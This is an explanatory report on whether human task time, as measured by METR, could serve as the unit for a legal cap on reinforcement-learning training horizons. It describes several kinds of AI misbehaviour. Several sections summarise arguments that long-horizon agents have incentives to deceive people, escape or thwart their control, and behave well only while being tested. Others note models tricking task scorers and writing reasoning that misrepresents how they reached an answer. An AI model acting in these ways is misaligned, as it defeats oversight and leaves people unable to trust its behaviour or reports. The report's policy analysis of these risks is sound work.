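# Human task time as the unit for a legal limit on reinforcement learning horizons

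## What would a horizon cap limit, and why does it need a unit?

A horizon cap would forbid developers to train AI models by reinforcement learning on tasks longer than a stated limit. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model acts and receives a score, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some researchers worry that long tasks reward planning far ahead, and that people could lose control of a capable system that does so. No known law contains such a cap. Anyone drafting a cap would have to choose a unit for task length. One candidate is human task time, the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, already uses this unit to track their progress.

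The question is now practical because language models work as agents that run commands, read the results and continue over many steps. According to *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), they do such work in software engineering, research and operations, and the length of work they can sustain grew from minutes to hours in two years.

### One training task, step by step

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at repairing software. The developer prepares a copy of a program that gets dates wrong in leap years, a written description of the fault, and a set of tests that the model cannot see. The model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. It writes some reasoning and then a command, such as one to list the program's files. The surrounding software, called a harness, runs the command and returns the output. An environment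 step is one such exchange, made up of an action by the model and the response from its surroundings. The model opens a file, changes a line, runs the program, gets the same fault, tries another line, and after perhaps forty steps signals that it is done. The hidden tests then run, and the score is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

The whole attempt is an episode. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, from a defined starting point to success, failure or time-out. The score in this example is an outcome reward, which depends on how the episode turned out, regardless of whether anyone would have approved of each step.

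Training then changes the model. In a simple version of the method, the model attempts the same task several times. If three of eight attempts pass, the average score is 3/8. Training raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in each passing attempt, with a weight of 1 − 3/8 = 5/8, and lowers the probability of those in each failing attempt, with a weight of 3/8. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight. Suppose a command at step 3 writes a small script that reproduces the fault. The command does not itself repair the program, but if it makes success at step 40 more likely, it will appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, and training will make it more common. The planning incentive is the extent to which training rewards an action for its later effects.

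A horizon cap relies on the fact that effects arriving after an episode ends earn no reward. The reasoning is that if episodes are shorter, training can reward planning only over a short stretch. The cap applies to training tasks, so it would not stop anyone from running the finished model for days. It also would not directly limit a model's time horizon. Human task time is a property of a task, and a model's time horizon is the human task time at which that model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%.

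### The case for short horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) distinguish AI systems with only short-term goals from those that plan their own long-term strategies. They compare the first kind to an engineer, whose bridge design others can judge on its merits, and the second to the head of a company, whose strategy nobody can assess with confidence until the company has carried it out. They expect most of AI's power to come from short-term systems, and they think people equipped with such systems could hold their own against an AI with long-term goals. They therefore suggest putting more effort into AI systems that are just as powerful but "restricted to short time horizons".

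Barak and Edelman explain why training matters with a case much like the leap-year repair. An AI programmer is rewarded in training whenever its code passes the tests. Once in use, it also writes the tests that will check its own later work. They argue that it would not plant a faulty test, accepting one low score to get high scores afterwards, because training maximised the reward for each task separately rather than the total over many tasks. They concede in a footnote that training in short episodes could still produce long-term goals by accident, though they expect this to be an easier problem than aligning a system meant to care about the long term. A commenter on the essay was less sure, because a system that had acquired long-term goals and could tell training from real use might behave as expected during training and then do as it liked in real use.

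In 2022 there was also reason to think that horizons would stay short without any rule. If a model receives its reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end, the chance of avoiding every dead end is (1 − *p*)^*H*. With *p* at 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000, so the model has almost no successes to learn from. Barak and Edelman made the general point without these figures, and added that RL had so far had little success outside games and other simple settings. That observation is now out of date. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) treats RL as a primary method for teaching models to use tools over long tasks, although doing it well is still an open problem.

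So restraint would have to come from somewhere else. In a comment on the essay, Jonathan Uesato pointed out that if companies at each moment build systems with the longest horizon that works, and no longer, they are doing what a company interested only in profit would do, and the horizon may increase year by year. Uesato suggested instead fixing a task with horizon *h*₁ and trying to solve it using only systems optimised over a shorter horizon *h*₂. The comment adds that long-horizon systems might be more powerful by only about as much as 50% more computing power would make them, and almost everyone would still choose them. But short-horizon systems could become the norm if enough researchers, leaders, regulators and members of the public agreed that long-horizon systems were more dangerous. A horizon cap would turn that norm into law, with *h*₂ as the legal limit.

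*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes an outright prohibition, though with a different target. It argues that the law should bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and put stringent controls on the resources needed to build them. The paper's concern is that an advanced system built to maximise its reward, when people can withhold that reward, has a strong incentive to take those people out of the loop if it gets the opportunity. It argues that long-term planning agents in general, including RL agents with long horizons, have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control.

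In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, Michael Cohen argued that testing long-term planning agents would not reliably show whether they are dangerous. A simulated chance to escape exposes a dangerous agent only if the agent believes the simulation is real. An agent that recognises the test has good reason to behave well until it is over. Years of successful tests on weaker systems would therefore be no guide to how stronger ones behave. Cohen said that nobody knows how to build a capable long-term planning agent that would reliably decline the chance to escape control, but he did not claim that every long-term planning agent would be harmful.

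In the same interview, Cohen described a design in which an RL agent works with a person inside a sealed room and maximizes only the reward from the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent can't affect the outside world in time to change its score, so it has no incentive to influence that world, however well it can model it. Cohen said such an agent could not interact with the economy at high frequency. A horizon cap uses an episode boundary without the sealed room, which makes it a weaker safeguard. Even during a short episode, an agent with internet access can act on whatever its tools reach.

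*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (Brandes, 2024) makes a related argument against RL itself, whatever the length of the task. It was written about three months after the AI company OpenAI reported using RL to train o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Brandes argues that a model trained only to predict human text is under weak pressure to surpass human ability and gains nothing from planning ahead. RL on hard problems rewards planning, and imitation of people no longer keeps the model's ability near the human level. The model's written reasoning also becomes less trustworthy, because training now favours any string of tokens that leads to a correct answer, including reasoning that misrepresents how the model got there.

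Brandes makes an exception for RL from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the score, because it makes models more helpful without adding much capability. Commenters questioned this exception, and one asked why RL with human feedback is safe if RL is dangerous because it rewards results. The same commenter preferred a modest text generator that reasons in readable steps, even one trained with RL, to a stronger one that reaches the same ability inside its own network. Brandes replied that nobody should take the level of ability as given, because the first priority is to stay below a dangerous one. Unlike a horizon cap, Brandes's rule would need a test for whether a training run aims at capability rather than a unit of length, and developers would have a strong incentive to describe their runs as aiming at something else.

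### What a cap would cost

Much of the value lies in long tasks. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) contrasts writing one function from a description, which may be a short-horizon task, with writing a whole codebase of functions that work together, which is a long-horizon one. Many important research tasks are also long, and the paper predicts that language models will need to improve at long tasks before they can automate research. Commercial work looks similar. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* describes real workflows that take dozens of tool calls, require a plan and must satisfy many constraints at once. Under a strict cap, developers could still sell agents for such work but could not use RL to train them on whole tasks of this kind.

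How limiting a horizon cap would be depends on whether long work can be split into short pieces. A reply apparently written by Barak under the 2022 essay gives the example of a self-driving car that crosses the United States from New York to Los Angeles. Its makers would train it to get from one point to the next, rather than sending it on the whole trip repeatedly and rewarding it only for arriving. If most valuable work can be split up in the same way, a cap would have little effect. But another participant in the thread expected any system that works on its own for long periods to involve at least some end-to-end training, and Uesato noted that such training had been very effective across machine learning.

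Barak and Edelman also argued that a horizon cap would sacrifice little because extra intelligence helps less as the horizon grows and the world becomes unpredictable. They compared this to weather forecasting, where heavy computation beats simple rules some days ahead but loses its advantage further out. They also cited cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance examinations, in which doctors averaged 7.4, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, and mayors 6.2, although the executives and mayors make longer-range decisions. The commenter who raised the problem of hidden long-term goals replied that such tests stop being informative at the top of the range, and that wealth and technology, unlike weather, have kept growing over long periods, which leaves plenty of room for long-term planning to help. The Swedish figures are weak evidence in any case, because they describe people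 whom voters and boards selected, and we can infer little from them about what a model gains from longer training tasks.

A model may succeed on longer tasks than those it was trained on, which is known as horizon generalisation. The more a model does this, the less ability is lost under a cap. But if skill at long work carries over from short tasks, a tendency to plan far ahead might carry over too, and the cap would then protect less. A cap also faces political difficulties. One commenter under Brandes's essay put the chance that humanity would stop at pure language models at approximately zero, because people want a system that does their work for them, and some would build it illegally or in countries without the law.

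### How long is "long"?

One attraction of regulating horizons, according to another reply that seems to be Barak's, is that a horizon might be easier to define than human values. Current definitions do not yet support this. Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if its horizon resembles that of taking over the world, with planning over large scales of time, complexity and numbers of agents. In their scheme, choosing shares to maximise next week's return is short-term, and maximising a company's market value over a decade is long-term. These examples leave open where the line falls between a week and a decade. Their bridge example is even harder to classify. They call designing the bridge a short-term goal because others can check the finished plan, but the design could take a team of engineers months, so a cap in human task time would treat it as long.

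Authors also disagree about how to classify games. Barak and Edelman call winning at chess a short-term goal, while *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* gives noughts and crosses as an example of a very simple long-horizon task.

The legal definition that Cohen and colleagues propose has the same gap, because it gives no number for "long". As the interviewer read it out to Cohen, a long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, which prefers plan A to plan B when it expects A to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". For enforcement, Cohen suggested writing this definition into law and adding proxies for capability, such as the number of computing operations used in training. Cohen called that proxy crude and left the threshold open, somewhere between 10^20 and upwards of 10^30 operations. Such a threshold would exempt small systems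 from the prohibition, but it would not settle whether a task that takes a person two days is long.

One difficulty is that length has more than one dimension. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the time over which consequences stay unresolved, the number of consequential actions since a clinician last reviewed the case, and the degree to which earlier actions shape later choices. A task can be short by one of these measures and long by another. For example, an agent that writes a single summary into a patient's record has taken one action, but that summary may influence doctors for years.

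Some proposals focus on the agent in use. In *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, Osogami (2025) would base regulation on the sequences of actions an agent takes on its own, which comes close to counting steps. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) want regulators to observe and intervene on agency itself, which they treat as measurable and distinct from intelligence. A horizon cap would apply earlier, to the training tasks. Barak and Edelman, Uesato and Brandes all discuss training, but none of them limits it in hours, tokens or steps, though others may have.

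### Four units and three tests

A legislator who wanted such a limit could choose among four units:

- Human task time is how long a skilled person would need for the task.
- A token count adds up the text that the model reads and writes during the episode.
- A count of environment steps records how often the model acts and its surroundings respond.
- Wall-clock runtime is the time that passes on a clock while the model works on the episode.

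For the leap-year repair, the four figures might be one hour of a programmer's work, 30,000 tokens, forty steps and ten minutes of computer running time. These numbers are invented, but they show why a cap has to name its unit. A limit of "one hour" means something quite different depending on whether it counts the programmer's time or the computer's.

The debate about training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, offers a precedent for choosing a unit. Regulators in the United States and the European Union already use training compute as a threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend that choice on four grounds: training compute correlates with capability and risk, it is quantifiable, developers can measure it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it. An earlier version of their abstract also lists ease of measurement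 and robustness to circumvention.

Heim and Koessler's list can be adapted into three tests for a unit of horizon length. First, developers and inspectors should be able to measure the unit for a given training task, preferably before training starts. Second, it should be hard to game, so that a developer cannot meet the limit on paper while training much as before. Third, it should track the planning incentive, rising and falling with how much training rewards distant effects. This last test replaces Heim and Koessler's correlation with capability and risk, because a horizon cap is meant to restrain planning. A unit can do very well on one test and badly on another. Runtime is easy to measure, for example, but a faster chip would bring the same episode under a runtime cap without changing what the model learns from it.

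## How is the human time for a task measured?

To measure human task time, METR writes a task, pays skilled people to attempt it, and combines the times of those who succeed. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and works out a time horizon for each model. A horizon cap would need only the human times.

### From a task to a number of minutes

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the method, a task consists of written instructions, starting materials such as code or data, and a program that scores the result from 0 to 1. Where partial scores are possible, METR decides by hand which score counts as success. The tasks are self-contained, so a person can do them without background knowledge that only a particular project's staff would have.

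The paper used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97, mostly problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems that should each take an expert about eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, which are single-step questions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. It needed them to measure models from before 2023.

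The paper gives examples across the whole range. In a three-second task, the person picks the shell script out of four file names. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Finding and fixing an error in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules only from sample files, takes 56 minutes. In an eight-hour task, the person writes custom code for graphics chips to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it thirty times faster.

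METR times people it calls baseliners. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley.

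METR keeps the attempts that the scorer accepts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which for *n* attempts is the *n*th root of the product. Suppose four programmers try the leap-year repair from the previous section. Three succeed, in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and the fourth gives up after three hours. The product of the three successful times is 216,000 and its cube root is 60, so the human task time is one hour. An ordinary average would give 70 minutes, because the slowest success affects it more.

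The fourth programmer's three hours are not counted. Failures like this are common. In the 2025 paper, only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that taking failed attempts into account would raise models' horizons by 28–47%.

When a task has too few successes, or no timed attempts at all, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time that someone took while checking that the task worked. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks without a usable measurement at 29%. The share is much higher among long tasks. When METR released an enlarged task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in early 2026, it had human measurements for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If the same pattern held for training tasks, a cap of a day or a week would apply mostly to estimated times.

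The resulting time is for someone new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, and expects someone who already knows the project to need less time.

### From task times to a model's time horizon

Once each task has a human time, METR runs the models on it. A harness gives the model its tools, and the model works through the task until it finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time. METR runs each model six times on each task, more than 1,000 runs in total. Software flags the runs in which the model may have tricked the scorer, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

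METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task and *t* is the task's human time in minutes, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β · log2(*t*)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when success and failure are equally likely. The number α is higher for more capable models. The number β is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. METR chooses the α and β that best match the model's record, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes.

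At the 50% time horizon, the left side is 0, so log2(*t*) = α/β and *t* = 2^(α/β). For a model with invented values of α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, α/β is 7 and the horizon is 2^7 = 128 minutes. The curve gives this model an 86% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 24% chance on an eight-hour one. If a later model has the same β and an α of 4.8, α/β is 8 and the horizon doubles to 256 minutes.

Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter horizon. For 80% success, the left side is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and the first model's horizon drops from 128 minutes to 26. This roughly fivefold drop is close to what Kwa and colleagues found for real models.

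A 50% horizon is an average over tasks that can differ greatly. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. It reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. They calculate that if human time were all that mattered, a model's runs on a task would all have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%. Something other than human time therefore makes some tasks easy and others hard for a given model.

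A cap would use *t* but not α or β. The leap-year repair has a human time of one hour whichever model trains on it, while α and β describe a finished model's performance. Nobody can work out from a model's horizon how long its training tasks were, because a model with a ten-hour horizon might have trained on ten-hour tasks or generalised from much shorter ones.

METR also stresses that a time horizon measures how hard tasks are, not how long a model works on them. On the tasks they complete, models are typically several times faster than people. Models often write working code on the first try and have less to look up, so they take fewer actions. METR does not report exact running times because these vary greatly with the hosting company and the harness.

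### The trend since 2025

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. They also found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total to 228, and revised the human time of 26 of the tasks it kept. The number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those since 2024.

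Part of that change came from the tasks. Under the new suite, the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Most of the new estimates are still within the old margins of error.

The table shows how much horizons changed. The first five rows are METR's estimates from the release of Time Horizon 1.1, before METR corrected a statistical error in March 2026. The last row is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR researcher Cotra (2026).

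| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the suite had few tasks hard enough to challenge it. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, and adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

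METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

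A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the Time Horizon 1.1 doubling times for models since 2023 and since 2024, and is much shorter than the seven months in the original paper. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach 167 hours in the middle of 2027.

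A cap written in human time would stay fixed while models' horizons grew past it. In March 2025, an eight-hour limit would have been almost ten times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the same limit would be one fifth of the horizon. If the five-to-one ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, such a model would succeed in about 80% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks before any further training. In the simple training method described earlier, a task that the model passes on every attempt doesn't change the model, because each attempt scores exactly the average. As horizons grew, the cap would therefore exclude a growing share of the tasks that models can still learn from. It wouldn't exclude all of them, because even models with long horizons fail some short tasks, as GPT-5's results show.

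### What counts as one task

Human hours add up to a sensible task length only if they belong to a single piece of work. METR therefore defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit that cannot be trivially split into independent pieces. It counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. It treats searching a 10-million-word text for a few facts the same way, because many people could search different parts at the same time.

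METR's typical example of a task that really does take many hours is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems. The later problems make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Extra workers would not help much, because each would first have to learn what the others had found.

METR's rule would matter a great deal in a law. Suppose a developer puts leap-year faults into 20 unrelated programs and asks a model to repair them all in one episode. Under the rule, this is a one-hour task done 20 times, although the model may write 20 times as many tokens as it would for a single repair. If the 20 programs instead exchange dates, so that a repair in one can break another, the work may be a single task of 20 hours or more. Both episodes could have the same number of steps and the same kind of final score.

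An inspector would have to judge the cases between these two, since "trivially" has no exact meaning. METR can settle doubtful cases when it designs its own tasks, and it has no reason to make them look short. A developer under a cap would want its tasks to look short, and might also split a connected project into pieces to meet the limit.

### Where human time predicts difficulty badly

METR chose human time because it predicts whether a model will succeed at a task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, calls the time that experts need "strongly predictive" of success. METR suggests this is because models often have the skill and knowledge for each step but struggle more to string many steps together.

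Nguyen and Fithian agree that the relation is strong across METR's software tasks, but they found a range of task lengths where it nearly disappears. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log2(*t*) in the formula with a smooth curve, *f*(log2(*t*)), which can rise faster in some places than in others but can never fall. They used one curve for all 26 models in the data. In a second version, they also let each task's difficulty differ from what its length would suggest.

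To test the new curves, they divided METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Both versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures they used. The improvement was largest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizon fell outside METR's 95% interval.

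The fitted curve is almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 25-minute task is, on average, barely harder for a model than a three-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also see no reason to assume that the straight line continues beyond about 30 hours, where METR's data ends.

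When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into minutes and then rescaled the values, the results almost matched METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are doubtful. But a cap would depend on the minutes themselves. Raising a limit from 3 minutes to 30 would admit tasks only slightly harder for models, while raising it from 30 minutes to five hours would admit much harder ones.

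Tasks of equal length can also differ in "messiness". Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of it, such as whether the situation changes during the work or whether resources are limited. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. The November 2026 update included work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Such work matters less for a cap at present, because RL is hard to apply where nobody can define success clearly or check it quickly. Developers mostly use RL on programming and mathematics tasks, which have automatic scorers like METR's.

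The relation between human time and AI success varies more outside software. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian cite 2026 work by Mertens and colleagues in which human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

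Questions about videos are the clearest exception. In July 2025 Kwa and Cheng of METR extended the method to new kinds of task and found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video questions. Questions about long videos were little harder for the models than questions about short ones. A person may need two hours to answer a question about a two-hour film, because they have to watch it. Under a one-hour cap, a developer could not use that question as a training task, even if the model takes in the whole film at once and answers in a single step.

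## How accurately could human time be assigned to training tasks?

METR has used its method to produce human times for 228 test tasks, mainly to measure a trend. A horizon cap would require human times for many thousands of training tasks, and each time would have to be accurate enough to determine whether a developer had broken the law.

A legal cap would require more accurate human times than a trend does, because the cap would depend on the hours themselves and the trend depends on how fast they grow. If every human time in METR's suite were twice the true value, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but horizons would still double at the same rate. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) calls the slope of the long-run trend more important than any one model's exact horizon, and admits to having done the least work that would establish a robust result.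 When ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less stable.

### How much people differ

In March 2026 METR estimated the random error using tasks that several people had completed. It assumed that each person's time is the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as its estimate of the true length. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of that estimate. Most people would therefore take between 2 hours 40 minutes and 24 hours on a task whose true length is eight hours.

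Averaging reduces this error. In METR's model, the natural logarithm of one person's time has a standard deviation of 0.78, which falls to 0.78/√*n* for the average of *n* successful attempts. With four successes, the standard deviation is 0.39, and 80% of averages fall within a factor of about 1.65. The estimate for the eight-hour task would then usually be between 4.9 and 13.2 hours.

METR also checked its estimates using tasks for which it had recorded a guess before anyone attempted them. About 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four of the later times, with a standard deviation of 1.05 on the same scale.

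These figures allow a rough calculation of how often a task above an eight-hour cap would be assigned a time of eight hours or less. The calculation assumes that errors are purely random and that METR's spread also holds for training tasks.

| True human time | Passes on one estimate | Passes on one timed attempt | Passes on the average of four timed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 35% | 30% | 15% |
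| 16 hours | 25% | 19% | 4% |
| 24 hours | 15% | 8% | 0.2% |

A developer could therefore include many overlong tasks in a training set in good faith. Suppose it drafts 1,000 tasks that truly take four hours and 1,000 that take 16, asks an expert to estimate the length of each, and keeps those estimated at eight hours or less. About 745 of the short tasks and 255 of the long ones pass, so about a quarter of the tasks in the training set are twice as long as the law allows. With four timed attempts per task, the share would be about 4%.

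The largest errors are likely to be among long tasks, because METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. METR also suspects that most of the times it assigned to its longest tasks are too high. When measurements are noisy, the highest values tend to be ones that random error has increased.

To see how much this matters, METR added extra noise to the task times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be without noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on the exact figure. Adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

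### Errors that extra attempts would not remove

Having more people attempt a task reduces random error in its recorded time, but not error that affects all of them in the same direction. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Horizons are measured in human task time, so the same factor applies to the tasks, and one recorded at eight hours could really take 3.5 hours or 18.4. METR's own estimate of the spread gives a factor of about 2.2.

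The choice of people can bias task times even when nobody picks fast or slow ones on purpose. METR expects top engineers, such as those at AI companies, to be faster than its baseliners. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that stronger baseliners attempted the harder tasks, which METR's public data cannot confirm or rule out. If so, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and a cap set in the upper part of the range would admit harder work than its number of hours suggests.

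A law would also have to specify which average to use. Suppose four people finish a task in 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. The geometric mean is the fourth root of 1,024, or about 5.7 hours, and the arithmetic mean is 30/4, or 7.5 hours. Under a six-hour cap, the task would be legal by the geometric mean and illegal by the arithmetic mean. METR says that using the arithmetic mean would raise its averages by about 25%. Both are defensible, since the geometric mean is usually closer to the time a typical person needs, and the arithmetic mean is what an employer would budget for if many people did the job.

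It would also have to deal with failed attempts. METR leaves them out because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But if someone works for three hours without finishing, that is some evidence that the task takes that person more than three hours. In the leap-year repair, the three successes gave a human task time of 60 minutes. If the fourth programmer, who gave up after 180 minutes, would have needed at least that long, the geometric mean of all four is at least 79 minutes. ErnestScribbler's correction for failures adds 28–47%, which would raise a recorded time of eight hours to between 10.2 and 11.8 hours.

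Familiarity with the code has the opposite effect. METR thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need in everyday work, because its baseliners are new to each task. The engineer who wrote a program's date functions might repair the leap-year fault in ten minutes, while a contractor might need an hour, mostly to read the code. A training task made from a company's own software would have both times, so a 30-minute cap would allow the task if the engineer's time counted and forbid it if the contractor's did.

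METR's convention of timing newcomers is probably better for a law than timing insiders, who differ in how well they know a project. A task invented for training may have no insiders, and the model usually starts without knowledge of the project too. The drawback is that a simple repair in a large codebase can count as a long task just because people read slowly.

Human time also depends on the tools people use. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. If baseliners could use the latest AI assistants, the release of a better assistant could bring an unchanged task below a six-hour cap. A law could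 avoid this by fixing the permitted tools, but its human times would become less realistic as people adopted newer ones.

Waiting creates a similar ambiguity. A person might spend an hour setting up an experiment, leave it to run for six hours, and spend another hour on the results. The task takes eight hours by the clock but only two hours of work. METR's pilot used "active human time", and a law could do the same. But then an experiment that runs for a month could be a two-hour task, even though its result arrives long after the decisions that produced it. If waiting counted instead, the human time would depend partly on the speed of the computer.

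### Tasks that nobody finishes

METR's average cannot be calculated for a task that nobody completes. If four experts each work on a problem for eight hours and none solves it, they might have needed another ten minutes or another ten years, or the task might be impossible because its instructions contain a mistake. METR estimates the time for such tasks, but the estimator has no successful attempt to base the estimate on.

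An inspector enforcing an eight-hour limit may only need to know whether a task takes more than eight hours, not whether it takes 20 or 200. The inspector could stop each attempt at eight hours and pass the task if more than half of the people had finished. This test uses the median, so it needs no times for those who failed and avoids the choice between two means. It would still treat a short but faulty task as too long.

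Some useful training tasks may have no human time to measure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. Some results settled questions that mathematicians had long been unable to answer. A developer could use a similar unsolved problem for RL, because a program can check a formal proof, but nobody could say how many hours a person would need to solve it. Treating every such problem as too long would keep a cap enforceable, but it would also forbid problems that have a short solution nobody has noticed.

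Projects that take months are also hard to time because people usually do them together. METR describes its measure as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace, meaning work that one person does in sequence. If five engineers finish a project in two weeks, they have done ten weeks of labour, but one engineer working alone might need more or less time than that. None of METR's tasks involves several exchanges with another person, so METR sees no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon would work alone or with a manager's usual feedback.

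### What it would cost to time people

METR calls baselining "super expensive", even for its small suite. If a skilled person costs $100 an hour, four eight-hour attempts at a task would cost $3,200, and four at each of 100,000 training tasks would cost $320 million. The work would take 3.2 million hours, or about 1,600 people working full time for a year.

That assumes every attempt succeeds. In METR's original paper, only about half of the attempts on longer tasks did. At that rate, getting four successes takes nearly eight attempts, and the cost of 100,000 tasks rises to about $620 million if failures last as long as successes. With shorter tasks of one hour each and no failures, the total would be $40 million.

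Sampling is far cheaper. Timing 500 randomly chosen tasks, with four eight-hour attempts at each, would cost $1.6 million. If none exceeded the limit, an inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of the tasks in the whole set did. In a set of 100,000, up to about 600 tasks could still exceed the limit.

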